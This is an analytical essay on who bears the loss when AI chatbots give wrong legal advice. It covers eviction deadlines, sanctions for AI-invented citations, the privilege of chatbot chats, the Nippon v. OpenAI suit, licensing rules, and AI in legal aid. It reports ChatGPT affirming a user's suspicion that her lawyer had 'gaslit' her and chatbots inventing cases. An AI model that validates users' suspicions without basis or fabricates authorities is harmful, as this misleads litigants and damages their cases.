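Suppose a tenant in California receives eviction papers. She has ten court days to file an answer, but she gets advice that she has 30. She waits, the landlord gets a default judgment, and the sheriff removes her. Her legal position then depends on where the advice came from.

| Source of the wrong date | Duty of care | Money to cover the loss | Where to complain | Confidentiality | Reopening the case |
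|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawyer | Clear | Often insurance | State bar | Strong | Near-automatic if the lawyer admits fault in time |
| Legal aid lawyer | Clear | Usually insurance | State bar or the office | Strong | Near-automatic if the lawyer admits fault in time |
| Court's chatbot | Doubtful | Little, because of immunity | The court | Unclear | Judge decides |
| Legal aid chatbot | Unsettled | Insurance, if it covers software | The organisation | Unclear | Judge decides |
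| General chatbot | Unsettled | The company's, but its terms limit claims | The company or a consumer agency | Disputed | Judge decides |

Lawyers owe competent work even to clients who don't pay. Oregon and Idaho require private lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, but most states don't. Legal aid offices usually have this insurance, and those with federal funding must also have a procedure for clients' complaints.

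Even so, getting money from a lawyer is hard. The tenant must prove that she would have won or got a better deal if her answer had arrived on time. If she owed three months' rent and had no defence, she would probably get nothing. Few lawyers want a malpractice case worth a few thousand dollars. A payment two years later also doesn't give her the flat back.

She most urgently needs the judgment cancelled, and California's rules on this favour people with lawyers. Under section 473(b) of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, if a lawyer swears within six months that their own mistake led to the default judgment, the judge must cancel it and make the lawyer pay the other side's reasonable costs. A tenant who relied on a chatbot has to persuade the judge that her mistake was excusable.

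If the date came from the court's own chatbot, she has a good excuse for filing late, but American courts and their staff are generally immune from claims for damages. Official mistakes also don't always excuse a late filing. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge gave a prisoner 17 days to appeal when the law allowed 14. He filed within the 17 days, but the US Supreme Court held that he was too late. Judges have more freedom to excuse a late answer than a late appeal, so the tenant's chances would be better than his.

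No settled rule covers a legal aid group's chatbot. The closest precedent may be *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered an airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong account of its refund rules. A charity that gives free help with a clear warning has a stronger defense than an airline selling tickets.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes several obstacles to compensation for people harmed by commercial tools. Many companies label their product "legal information" or "self-help" in their terms and disclaim liability, although the software in effect gives advice. Proving how an opaque system failed requires expensive experts. A start-up with thousands of users may not be able to pay them all after a systematic error. Suing also requires the legal skill and money that the user lacked in the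 first place. The largest AI companies could afford to pay, but their terms also protect them. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American users, for example, capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was more.

### Penalties for invented citations

Nobody counts the deadlines that people miss because of AI. Invented court cases are better documented because judges write about them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 such decisions by late November 2026.

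The number of cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, though some decisions may reach him late, which would make the decline smaller. He thinks the total is low, all things considered.

People without lawyers account for most of the cases. As of 12 October 2026, they made up 885 of the 1,492 American entries, according to the legal data company Vaquill. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's list of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, 64% involved people without lawyers. In Canada, Law360 Canada found self-represented litigants in 87 of 111 decisions. Nobody knows how many filings by either group used AI, so these shares don't show that lay people make such errors more often than lawyers do.

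Most courts respond mildly. Charlotin's entries dated 31 March to 8 April 2026 include 35 from self-represented litigants:

| What the court did | Entries |
|---|---|
| No penalty listed | 9 |
| Gave a warning or admonishment | 16 |
| Ordered the person to explain | 2 |
| Struck out papers or gave them no weight | 3 |
| Ordered the person to pay costs | 1 |
| Dismissed a case or claim | 4 |

About one in nine therefore lost a case or claim, though some of those might have failed anyway. One of the four also had to pay costs.

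Fines tend to be small for a first mistake. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, cited fictitious cases in a motion against his employer. The employer's lawyers asked for $7,000, but the judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Court filings indicate that he had already spent $1,800 on a certificate course about AI ethics and invented citations.

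Much larger sums usually involve more than a single bad citation. A man who sued for the rights to single-character web addresses such as "a.com" faces an order to pay $66,000 in lawyers' fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. He had cited invented cases and threatened further lawsuits, and he has appealed. An English court ordered a former solicitor to pay £24,727 after he cited at least 27 cases that his regulator couldn't find, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. He denied using AI, and because he had legal training, his penalty is a poor guide to what a tenant would face.

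Outcomes are also hard to predict. Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026) describes three American state appeals courts that dealt with such errors by self-represented people in spring 2026. One dismissed the case, another awarded thousands of dollars in fees and the third only gave a warning. People without lawyers can't search commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI invents cases, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), and penalties address neither problem.

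Judges rarely accept good faith as a full excuse. In May 2025, a man in Israel asked a court to let him speak at a conference. He disclosed that AI had helped with his request and asked the judge to treat any error as an honest mistake. The request cited judgments that didn't exist. The judge denied the request on its merits and ordered him to pay 500 shekels.

Lawyers face heavier penalties. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which an attorney had to pay the other side more than $55,000 and the judge recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise. An Oregon judge not only penalised lawyers for citing invented authorities but also permanently dismissed their clients' claims. Those clients can try to recover their loss from the lawyers, but a self-represented person who loses a claim this way has no adviser to sue.

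### Can the other side read the conversation?

A tenant might tell a chatbot that she stopped paying rent because she lost her job, and only later mention the broken heating. If her landlord could obtain that conversation, he could use it to argue that the heating was an afterthought. If she had told a lawyer the same thing, attorney–client privilege would normally keep it secret. American law also protects "work product", material that a party or lawyer prepares for a lawsuit.

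Two federal rulings from February 2026 applied these rules to chatbots and reached opposite results. In the New York case, the FBI searched the home of Bradley Heppner, a securities fraud defendant, and found about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that he created them after receiving a grand jury subpoena. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that neither protection applied. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it.

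Bloomberg Government reports that a Michigan judge protected a woman's ChatGPT data under the work-product rule in her employment discrimination case because she had no lawyer. Later that year, a Texas court protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute, according to the Hebrew article *Did You Consult AI Before You Went to a Lawyer?* (Gil, 2026).

None of these rulings binds judges elsewhere. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that the New York ruling left open, including whether a client is protected if her lawyer tells her to use AI, and whether a private tool or a different privacy policy would change the result. If other courts follow both February rulings, a tenant who represents herself will have more protection for her chatbot conversations than someone who has a lawyer and uses a chatbot without telling the lawyer. But the work-product rule covers preparation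 for a lawsuit, so it may not protect questions the tenant asked months earlier, when she first fell behind on rent.

Lawyers who reviewed chatbot transcripts for Escher and colleagues found that some chatbots asked for sensitive information irrelevant to the legal advice. Professional rules require lawyers to keep such information confidential, but those rules don't apply to AI companies.

### Lawsuits over an AI's legal advice

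In the best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT's legal advice, an insurance company says the advice cost it money. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), the insurer alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. He told her she had signed away that right. She gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had, and she fired her lawyers. She then used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, and one filing cited an invented case.

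Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts and practising law without a licence. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a person, so it can't practise law or intend harm. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for the tool it makes, and that OpenAI's training choices shaped the advice. The case was still pending in October, and no court has yet decided whether a chatbot can practise law.

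A victory for Nippon would do little for Dela Torre, because any damages would go to the insurer, which accuses her of abusing the courts. It might push AI companies to build in more refusals. *Designed to Cross* advocates this, and treats the failure to separate legal information from advice as a design defect. More refusals could protect the next person in her position, but would make it harder for tenants to get a straight answer about their own deadlines.

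Government agencies can act without waiting for a user to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence. But the case was about advertising, so a company that promises little and adds a disclaimer would be harder to penalize this way, even if a user lost her home by following its advice.

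### Who may give legal advice

American rules on unlicensed practice generally let anyone give legal information but allow only lawyers to apply the law to a person's situation. A website can state that California tenants usually have ten court days to answer an eviction suit. A tenant served on Monday the 2nd needs to know that she must file by Monday the 16th, but telling her so comes much closer to legal advice.

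#### Protection for users

Supporters of these rules point out that licensed lawyers must pass exams, put clients first, keep their secrets and answer to a body that can suspend them. Escher and colleagues cite immigrants who missed deadlines for legal residency or faced deportation after relying on unlicensed advisers. They want authorities to apply these rules and consumer protection law to chatbots. But a fine or an order to stop doesn't compensate the person who got bad advice, and she generally can't sue an unlicensed adviser for malpractice because no lawyer–client relationship exists.

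#### A barrier that leaves the poor with nothing

Critics reply that the rules mainly protect lawyers from competition, and some evidence supports them. Escher and colleagues cite research in which lawyers made more of the complaints than consumers did, and most enforcement officials reported few serious injuries a year. That could also mean that people don't notice bad advice, as with other legal help. Kalish's history supports both views. Illinois's highest court defended the state's licensing law in 1841 as a protection against unskilled "pretenders", but in 1917 the state banned companies from providing legal services after they began competing with lawyers for business work.

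Lifting restrictions on legal software doesn't by itself protect users. In 1999, a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and other documents, amounted to practising law in Texas. The state legislature then exempted software that carries a disclaimer, so Texans could buy the program, but only with a warning not to rely on it as they would on a lawyer.

#### Supervised exceptions

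Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved companies may offer legal services that ordinary licensing rules would forbid, including help from software or from people who aren't lawyers. The companies must report complaints, which lets the regulator restrict or expel a provider that causes harm. This works best for harms that users recognise, because a tenant who never learns that she had a defence won't complain.

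In 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield, an AI firm that helps small creditors recover debts. Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry professional insurance. The client approves each step, and the system can't propose case law, which removes the most obvious risk of invented cases. Garfield launched with letters for as little as £2, so accountability doesn't necessarily make AI help expensive. But its work is narrow and repetitive, and nobody has shown that the same approach could cover its costs when serving tenants with complicated facts and ten days to respond.

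#### New York's liability bill

New York bill S7263 would make companies pay for a chatbot's bad professional advice. It covers "substantive" answers that a person couldn't lawfully give without a licence. According to Dechert, users could sue for their actual losses and, if the violation was wilful, for legal fees. By 4 March 2026 the bill had reached its third reading in the Senate, but both houses and the governor still had to approve it.

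Under the New York bill, warning users that they are talking to software would not protect the company. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that the bill exempts developers who only license their technology to others. If a legal aid group built a chatbot on a licensed model and it gave a user the wrong deadline, the group could therefore have to pay while the model's developer paid nothing. OpenAI could still be liable for ChatGPT because it operates ChatGPT itself. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill covers far more than chatbots that pose as lawyers and leaves courts to guess where information ends and advice begins. A cautious company might respond by refusing to answer most questions about a user's own case.

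### The same loss in two households

Suppose that a wrong deadline costs a tenant $3,000 in moving expenses, a new deposit and court costs. This is 15% of a year's income for a household on $20,000, but 3% for one on $100,000. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that losing a given percentage hurts equally at any level. With income $Y$ and loss $L$, the harm is then:

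$$\ln\left(\frac{Y}{Y-L}\right)$$

This gives 0.163 for the poorer household and 0.030 for the richer one, so the same $3,000 does more than five times as much harm to the poorer household. The formula probably understates the difference, because it leaves out that a family with no savings may have to borrow at high interest, or move too far away for one of them to keep a job. The richer household can also pay a lawyer to get the judgment cancelled before the sheriff arrives.

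*Spreading the Risk* proposes liability insurance to share such losses among all users. Insurers would pay fixed compensation for certain failures without a lawsuit, and charge more to services that make more mistakes. If one user in 50 lost $3,000, compensation would cost $60 per user. Under the logarithmic assumption, this insurance would be worth about $65 to the household on $20,000, leaving $5 per user for administration. The insurance would be worth more if the loss led to debt or unemployment.

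The proposal has practical problems too. Someone still has to decide whether the chatbot caused the loss, and a single outdated rule could produce thousands of claims at once. Users of a free chatbot are unlikely to pay $60, so the company or the government would have to.

### When the alternative is no help

Defenders of AI reply that most poor people don't have an insured lawyer to begin with. This argument is strong in eviction cases, where many tenants would never have filed an answer anyway and so lose nothing when a chatbot gives them the wrong deadline.

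Suppose that 45 of 100 tenants would answer on time without AI. A chatbot persuades 15 others to answer on time but gives 3 of the 45 a wrong date, so the total rises to 57. Banning the chatbot would hurt more tenants than it protected, which is a good reason to allow it. But the three tenants who were given a wrong date lost a chance they would otherwise have had, and the gains of the other 15 don't compensate them. The overall benefit doesn't settle who should pay for those three losses.

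Making the company pay for every loss could also eliminate the benefits of AI legal help, since a firm that earns almost nothing from a tenant's question could easily avoid liability by refusing to answer. A less burdensome remedy would be to let tenants reopen their cases. California could do this by extending its rule for lawyers' mistakes to people who relied in good faith on a chatbot's wrong date. Landlords would face some delay, and some tenants would invent an excuse, but the saved conversation would show what the chatbot had told them. Tenants who used the conversation as evidence would have to give up some privacy.

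The reply is weaker when a bad legal step would leave someone worse off than doing nothing. *Spreading the Risk* gives the example of Joe, whose airline owes him $50 for a cancelled flight. With a $10 AI adviser he can afford to claim, and if the adviser is mediocre, he is just less likely to win. But if the court penalises him for citing invented cases, he may lose far more than $50 and would have been better off not claiming. The stakes are higher in immigration cases, where Escher and colleagues' reviewers found chatbots suggesting steps that could make migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them.

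When a chatbot replaces a legal aid client's lawyer, the client loses the lawyer's insurance, stronger confidentiality and, in California, a near-automatic right to reopen the case, even if the chatbot makes no more mistakes than the lawyer did.

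## Does AI let legal aid serve more people, or replace its lawyers?

A legal aid client gives up much less when her lawyer uses AI than when a chatbot replaces the lawyer, because the lawyer still checks the work. Most legal aid staff who use AI say it saves them time, and in one randomised test it made benefits caseworkers more accurate. No reliable evidence yet shows that these gains help legal aid serve more clients or win more cases. Even if AI saved a fifth of lawyers' time, American legal aid would still turn away more than a third of eligible applicants. A budget cut proposed in Congress could also reduce its capacity by more than AI increases it.

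### The first field study

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) describe what they believe was the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. They surveyed 202 legal aid professionals and gave 91 people free access to paid tools for one to two months, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. A random subset also got "concierge" support: office hours, examples from colleagues and help with problems. A draft of the results appeared in March 2024, so the tools tested are now several generations old.

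By the end of the study, 90% of participants said they were more productive and 75% planned to keep using AI. But only a quarter rated the increase as medium or high, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*, so most gains were apparently small. Participants kept to tasks where a mistake would do little damage, such as summaries, preliminary research, first drafts and putting legal language into plain English. One programme director in North Carolina turned a power of attorney template into a fillable form for volunteer lawyers.

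The study randomly assigned some participants to receive extra support, but it had no comparison group without AI, and participants judged their own productivity. It is therefore better evidence about training than about the tools. Among those with extra support, 88% reported a positive effect, compared with 62% of the others. Women were a third as likely as men to be using AI at the start, but by the end the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. An office that buys AI licences without training its staff may get much less from them.

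Many offices have since adopted AI. LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that 74% of legal aid organisations use it, based on a survey by the legal software company Everlaw and several partners. The 37% comparison figure for the whole profession covers only generative AI, so the real difference may be smaller.

### Better answers from caseworkers and advisers

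The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from caseworkers who help people claim public benefits but aren't lawyers. Nava Labs, the donor-funded arm of an American company that works on government services, built them a chatbot that searches approved documents, explains the rules in plain language and links to its sources. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of the chatbot's answers with 125 caseworkers, using hypothetical client questions drawn from real experience. Seeing the chatbot's answer improved their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions. If that is a relative gain, a caseworker who used to get half the questions right would now get 70% right.

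The team then ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, asking an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. Results were inconclusive on whether it made the work less burdensome. A chatbot can raise accuracy only on the questions staff ask it, so the gain in everyday work was probably much smaller than in the earlier trial. Some of the evaluators work for Nava, though others are at Georgetown and Cornell universities.

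In England, advisers at the charity Citizens Advice have a similar tool called Caddy. It drafts an answer from the charity's own guidance, and a supervisor checks the draft before the adviser uses it. In a randomised trial, some of the advisers' queries went to Caddy and others directly to a supervisor, as before. *Caddy*, a summary from the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and its partners, reports that 80% of the drafts needed no changes and that checked answers came back in about four minutes.

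The summary also reports that advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times more likely to resolve clients' problems. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* describes the same result as advisers being 1.5 times more likely to say they could resolve clients' problems. That is a weaker finding, because an adviser may feel confident about a benefits appeal that the client goes on to lose. UKAuthority adds that the results come from more than 1,000 calls.

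Sargeant (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence & justice* that the government team has published the trial's headline results but not its design, methods of analysis or limitations, or anything about the clients' experience. Caddy had nonetheless reached six local offices, and national expansion was planned for 2026.

The British debt charity Money Advice Trust has piloted an AI tool for a narrower task, drafting the letter that confirms what an adviser told a client. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that two pilots produced over 500 letters, of which more than 45% were ready to send and a further 47% needed at most two or three minutes of editing. The task suits AI because the adviser took part in the conversation and can quickly spot an error. A lawyer checking an AI summary of a file she has never read has much more work to do.

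### How much time does checking take?

The legal aid groups in Hagan and Al Haider's 2026 Stanford course wanted help with tasks that take up lawyers' time. One group's lawyers spend 30 to 60 minutes writing a letter that asks a landlord to accommodate a tenant's disability. The students' tools are still prototypes, so there are no savings to report from real cases. But the projects show why the time lawyers spend checking a draft matters as much as the time AI takes to write it.

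A student team built a tool to find legal defects in eviction notices. The team argued that a five-minute check with 70% accuracy, followed by five minutes of a lawyer's review, is better than a 20-minute check with 90% accuracy. That is true only if the lawyer catches most of the errors in that time. To help her do so, the tool gave the relevant statute, a reason and an exact quotation from the notice for every decision. The team also had trouble measuring the tool's accuracy, because two experienced reviewers who labelled the same notices disagreed with each other about as often as with the model.

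In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people, nearly all current or former American public defenders, about which work AI could take over. The interviews continued until March 2026. Public defenders represent people accused of crimes who can't afford a lawyer, so their work differs from civil legal aid, but they are similarly short of time. Sixteen of the 17 wanted AI to help with evidence, especially hours of police camera recordings. One said a tool that showed where to fast-forward had saved two hours.

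The interviewees expected much less help with arguing in court, planning a defence or winning a client's trust. All of them insisted on checking AI's output, and some would still watch the recordings themselves, which reduces the time saved. Clients' use of chatbots can also add work. One lawyer said some clients arrive with ideas from ChatGPT that "we have to try to talk them out of". At the time of the interviews, 59% of the interviewees had never used AI for work.

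The evaluations measured different things:

| Evaluation | Time | Accuracy or quality | People served | Clients' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and Kim | Staff's own view of their productivity | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Answers to hypothetical questions | No | No |
| *Caddy* | Minutes per answer | Drafts that needed no changes | No | Only advisers' own view |
| Money Advice Trust | Minutes of editing | Letters that needed no changes | No | No |
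| Hagan and Al Haider | No | Mostly invented cases | No | No |
| Cheong and colleagues | Lawyers' opinions | Lawyers' opinions | No | No |

Most AI tools in the UK justice system have no published evaluation. For the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, Sargeant mapped 45 tools in use or development in or around the system by July 2026. Only 7 had a public evaluation, and 22 of the 27 tools in live use had none. In three of the seven evaluations, government bodies assessed government tools, and a vendor commissioned another. Some organisations may have tested their tools privately, but Sargeant found no UK study of how AI affected the people whose cases it helped to sort, advise on or decide.

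In a 2021 Australian study that Sargeant cites, Justice Connect's intake classifier scored 0.67 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 but 0.54 for older people.

### How many more clients could a 20% saving allow?

Imagine a legal aid office with ten lawyers, each of whom serves 50 clients a year. It gets 980 eligible applicants and can help 500 of them. That is 51%, the same share as LSC's grantees managed in their 2021 count. If AI cuts the time each client takes by 20%, each lawyer can serve 62.5 clients and the office can serve 625. In general, if AI saves a share $s$ of the time per client, the number of clients can grow by:

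$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Cutting the time per client by 20% therefore lets the office serve 25% more clients. It still turns away 355 people, down from 480. To serve all 980, it would have to cut that time by 49%.

A time saving of 20% is optimistic. If lawyers spend half their time on documents and the rest on hearings, negotiations and talking to clients, AI must cut the time spent on documents by 40%, after allowing for checking, to save that much. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Arzilli, Lynch and Page) found that staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day on eight routine tasks by using Microsoft's Copilot assistant. That is about 4% of a working day, which would let the imaginary office serve only 21 more people. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that the 3,549 participants mostly worked in central office roles. Current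 tools can do more than those in the trial, which ended in March 2025, and legal work involves more drafting than many office jobs, so the saving for lawyers could well be larger.

The office might also spend the time it saves on its existing clients, whose problems it may lack the resources to resolve fully. If full representation takes about 12 hours, as it did in the Massachusetts Housing Court trial, a 20% saving frees roughly 2.5 hours. That is enough to give one more tenant limited help, or to do more for a tenant who already has a lawyer. Measuring progress by the number of clients served would miss the extra help for existing clients.

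Some legal aid organisations report much larger increases. In Context's *Legal aid and AI help poor Americans close 'justice gap'*, the director of the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino said his office used to serve about 2,500 people a year and now serves 8,000 to 10,000. He also said AI could cut an interview of an hour or two to 15 minutes. But AI alone could explain the increase only if the office handled each client in less than a third of the time. He described the AI work as initial experiments, and the office had been moving from paper to other technology since the pandemic. It may also be giving many of the new clients briefer help.

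LawNext's *How AI Is Helping Legal Aid Serve 50% More Clients* takes its headline figure from a programme run by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. Serving 50% more clients would require cutting the time spent on each by a third. That is possible for offices that mostly prepare documents, but a vendor's figure is weak evidence without a comparison group.

### More clients or fewer lawyers?

A funder could turn the same 20% saving into fewer lawyers. The table shows what would happen in the imaginary office:

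| Change | Lawyers | Clients served | Applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 500 | 480 |
| AI saves 20% | 10 | 625 | 355 |
| AI saves 20%, and the funder cuts two posts | 8 | 500 | 480 |
| AI saves 4%, and the funder cuts two posts | 8 | 417 | 563 |
| AI saves 20%, and the budget halves | 5 | 313 | 667 |

If the funder cuts two posts and AI saves 20% of lawyers' time, all 500 clients still have a lawyer, but nobody new gets help. If the funder makes the same cuts based on an exaggerated estimate and AI saves only 4%, 83 people lose help. An evaluation that measured only time saved would show the same success whether the office served 625 people or 500.

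#### Legal aid budgets

The halved budget is close to what the House has considered. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) received $560 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $540 million for 2026, after the White House had proposed abolishing it, according to LSC's *In bipartisan show of support, House passes $540M for legal services*. In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill that would give LSC only $268 million for 2027, as LASP's *Federal funding update* reports. LSC says 2.8 million Americans would lose legal help. Many legal aid offices have other funders, so they would usually lose less than half of their budgets.

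Congress had not settled funding for the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) by early December. A Senate draft includes money for LSC, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Johnson (2026), in *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess*, reports that lawmakers must extend federal funding by 11 December to avoid a government shutdown.

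The Legal Services Corporation's *LSC FY27 Budget* requests far more funding and puts the cost of serving every eligible applicant at $2.1 billion, nearly four times the corporation's current funding. It reports that local offices turn away nearly 2 million eligible people a year for lack of resources. The 2021 count implies a little over 900,000 refusals, but it covers problems rather than people, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. On either figure, a 25% increase in capacity would still leave most of those turned away without help.

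In England and Wales, the main limit on whom legal aid can serve is which cases it covers. Since 2013, the Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act has excluded most debt, employment and welfare benefits cases and many family and housing disputes. Even if AI helps lawyers work faster, they can't claim legal aid fees for excluded cases. In 2025, the government decided to raise fees for housing and immigration work after decades without an increase, which may keep some firms from leaving the field. AI could also help those firms by reducing their losses on fixed-fee cases. Charities such as Citizens Advice can help with excluded problems, so a tool like Caddy may help them serve people whom legal aid lawyers can't.

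#### Has anyone used AI as a reason to cut staff?

In the evaluations and budget figures described so far, no funder or service cited AI when it cut lawyers' posts or steered people to self-help. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because evaluators study tools rather than budgets, and an office that buys software and leaves a vacancy unfilled doesn't have to explain why.

Funders have also cut legal aid for reasons other than AI. The Legal Services Corporation's 1983 funding of $241 million would be worth $760 million today, according to its *House advances funding bill* (2026). Its current budget is almost 30% less than that.

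The risk remains because policymakers already present AI as an answer to unmet need. In the policy brief that accompanies her review, Sargeant warns that this risks "substituting a tool for the investment the system requires". Even if no lawyers are dismissed, funding may not keep up with need, leaving poor people in the lower tier that Simshaw described. To detect this, funders would have to publish how many lawyers each service employs, how many clients get full representation, and how many get only a link or an AI-written answer. If the number of people "served" rises while the number with a lawyer falls, self-help is probably replacing representation.

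### What good tools cost

Jim Sandman, who co-leads the American Bar Association's task force on AI, told Context that "the best generative AI tools are not cheap". He fears that firms with rich clients will buy them and legal aid offices won't. Some public defenders in the study by Cheong and colleagues already had trouble getting technology. One who worked alone couldn't afford Westlaw, a standard legal database much older than generative AI, and used a free one instead. Another needed the county's approval for any new tool, which was slow and uncertain.

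Cost is a less convincing explanation for larger offices. If a lawyer costs an office $100,000 a year and an AI licence costs $2,000, the licence pays for itself by saving 2% of her time. Legal Services Corporation's *Why is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster than Other Legal Professionals?* reports that legal aid staff in the Everlaw survey did not name cost as the greatest obstacle. Several companies also offer free or discounted licences, but Law360's *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* points out that many offices lack the staff to investigate and introduce AI.

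Besides the licence, offices pay for training, hosting, supervision and updating the tool when the law changes. One of the Stanford teams had built its letter-writing tool without working out what it would cost to run. A discount can also end after an office has rebuilt its work around one company's product. Sargeant therefore wants public bodies, before they buy, to insist on clear prices and the ability to change provider.

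### Designs that keep a person within reach

In Caddy, a person sees the AI's answer before the client does. Developers describe this kind of human review for 17 of the 45 tools that Sargeant mapped. Ten have no such review, and it is unclear whether the other 18 do. No UK evaluation has tested whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. If 80% of drafts need no changes, a busy supervisor may get used to approving them and then approve some of the 20% that do need changes.

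One Stanford team planned an app to help tenants who had lost by default ask the court to reopen their cases. In the team's tests, stressed users tended to trust a polished draft too much, so a tenant days away from a lockout might swear to a statement that contained mistakes. Because users couldn't do the checking, the team turned the app into a tool for trained staff. It concluded that being "better than nothing" was a good reason to build such a tool but not to release it without supervision.

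This protects the tenants whom staff have time to see, but not those the office turns away. Chien and Kim expect that giving lawyers AI will only modestly increase the number of people served. They see more potential in tools that legal aid lawyers design for the public, perhaps with a certificate of quality. Whether clients can use such tools depends on what they can do for themselves. Hastings, Cotterell and Bruce (2026) make this point about Australia's community legal centres in *Artificial intelligence and access to justice at the ‘shop front’*.

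A compromise is to offer the public a tool supported by staff, as Sargeant recommends for sensitive areas of law. The Stanford course's phone intake system works this way. An early version told callers at the end of the call that they didn't qualify. The students replaced this with a provisional result for a person to review, partly because callers who expected a refusal might give false answers. The system also transfers distressed or hostile callers to staff and warns the staff what to expect.

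The first good evidence on a public tool of this kind may come from a randomised trial in London of Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice, drafts letters and connects people to other services. Change Please, a British social enterprise, built the chatbot, and Southwark Council, King's College London and the Centre for Homelessness Impact are helping to test it. Results are expected in spring 2027. The trial is the only evaluation in progress that Sargeant found among the 45 tools.

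Letting chatbot users talk to a person also takes staff time. Suppose the imaginary office offers a supervised chatbot to the 480 applicants it would otherwise turn away, and a quarter of them ask for a person and talk for 20 minutes. The calls take 40 hours a year, about one working week. But if 20 of those callers need full representation at 30 hours each, the office must find another 600 hours, or 40% of the time of a lawyer who spends 1,500 hours a year on cases. Without those hours, staff can only tell those callers that nobody is free to take their cases.
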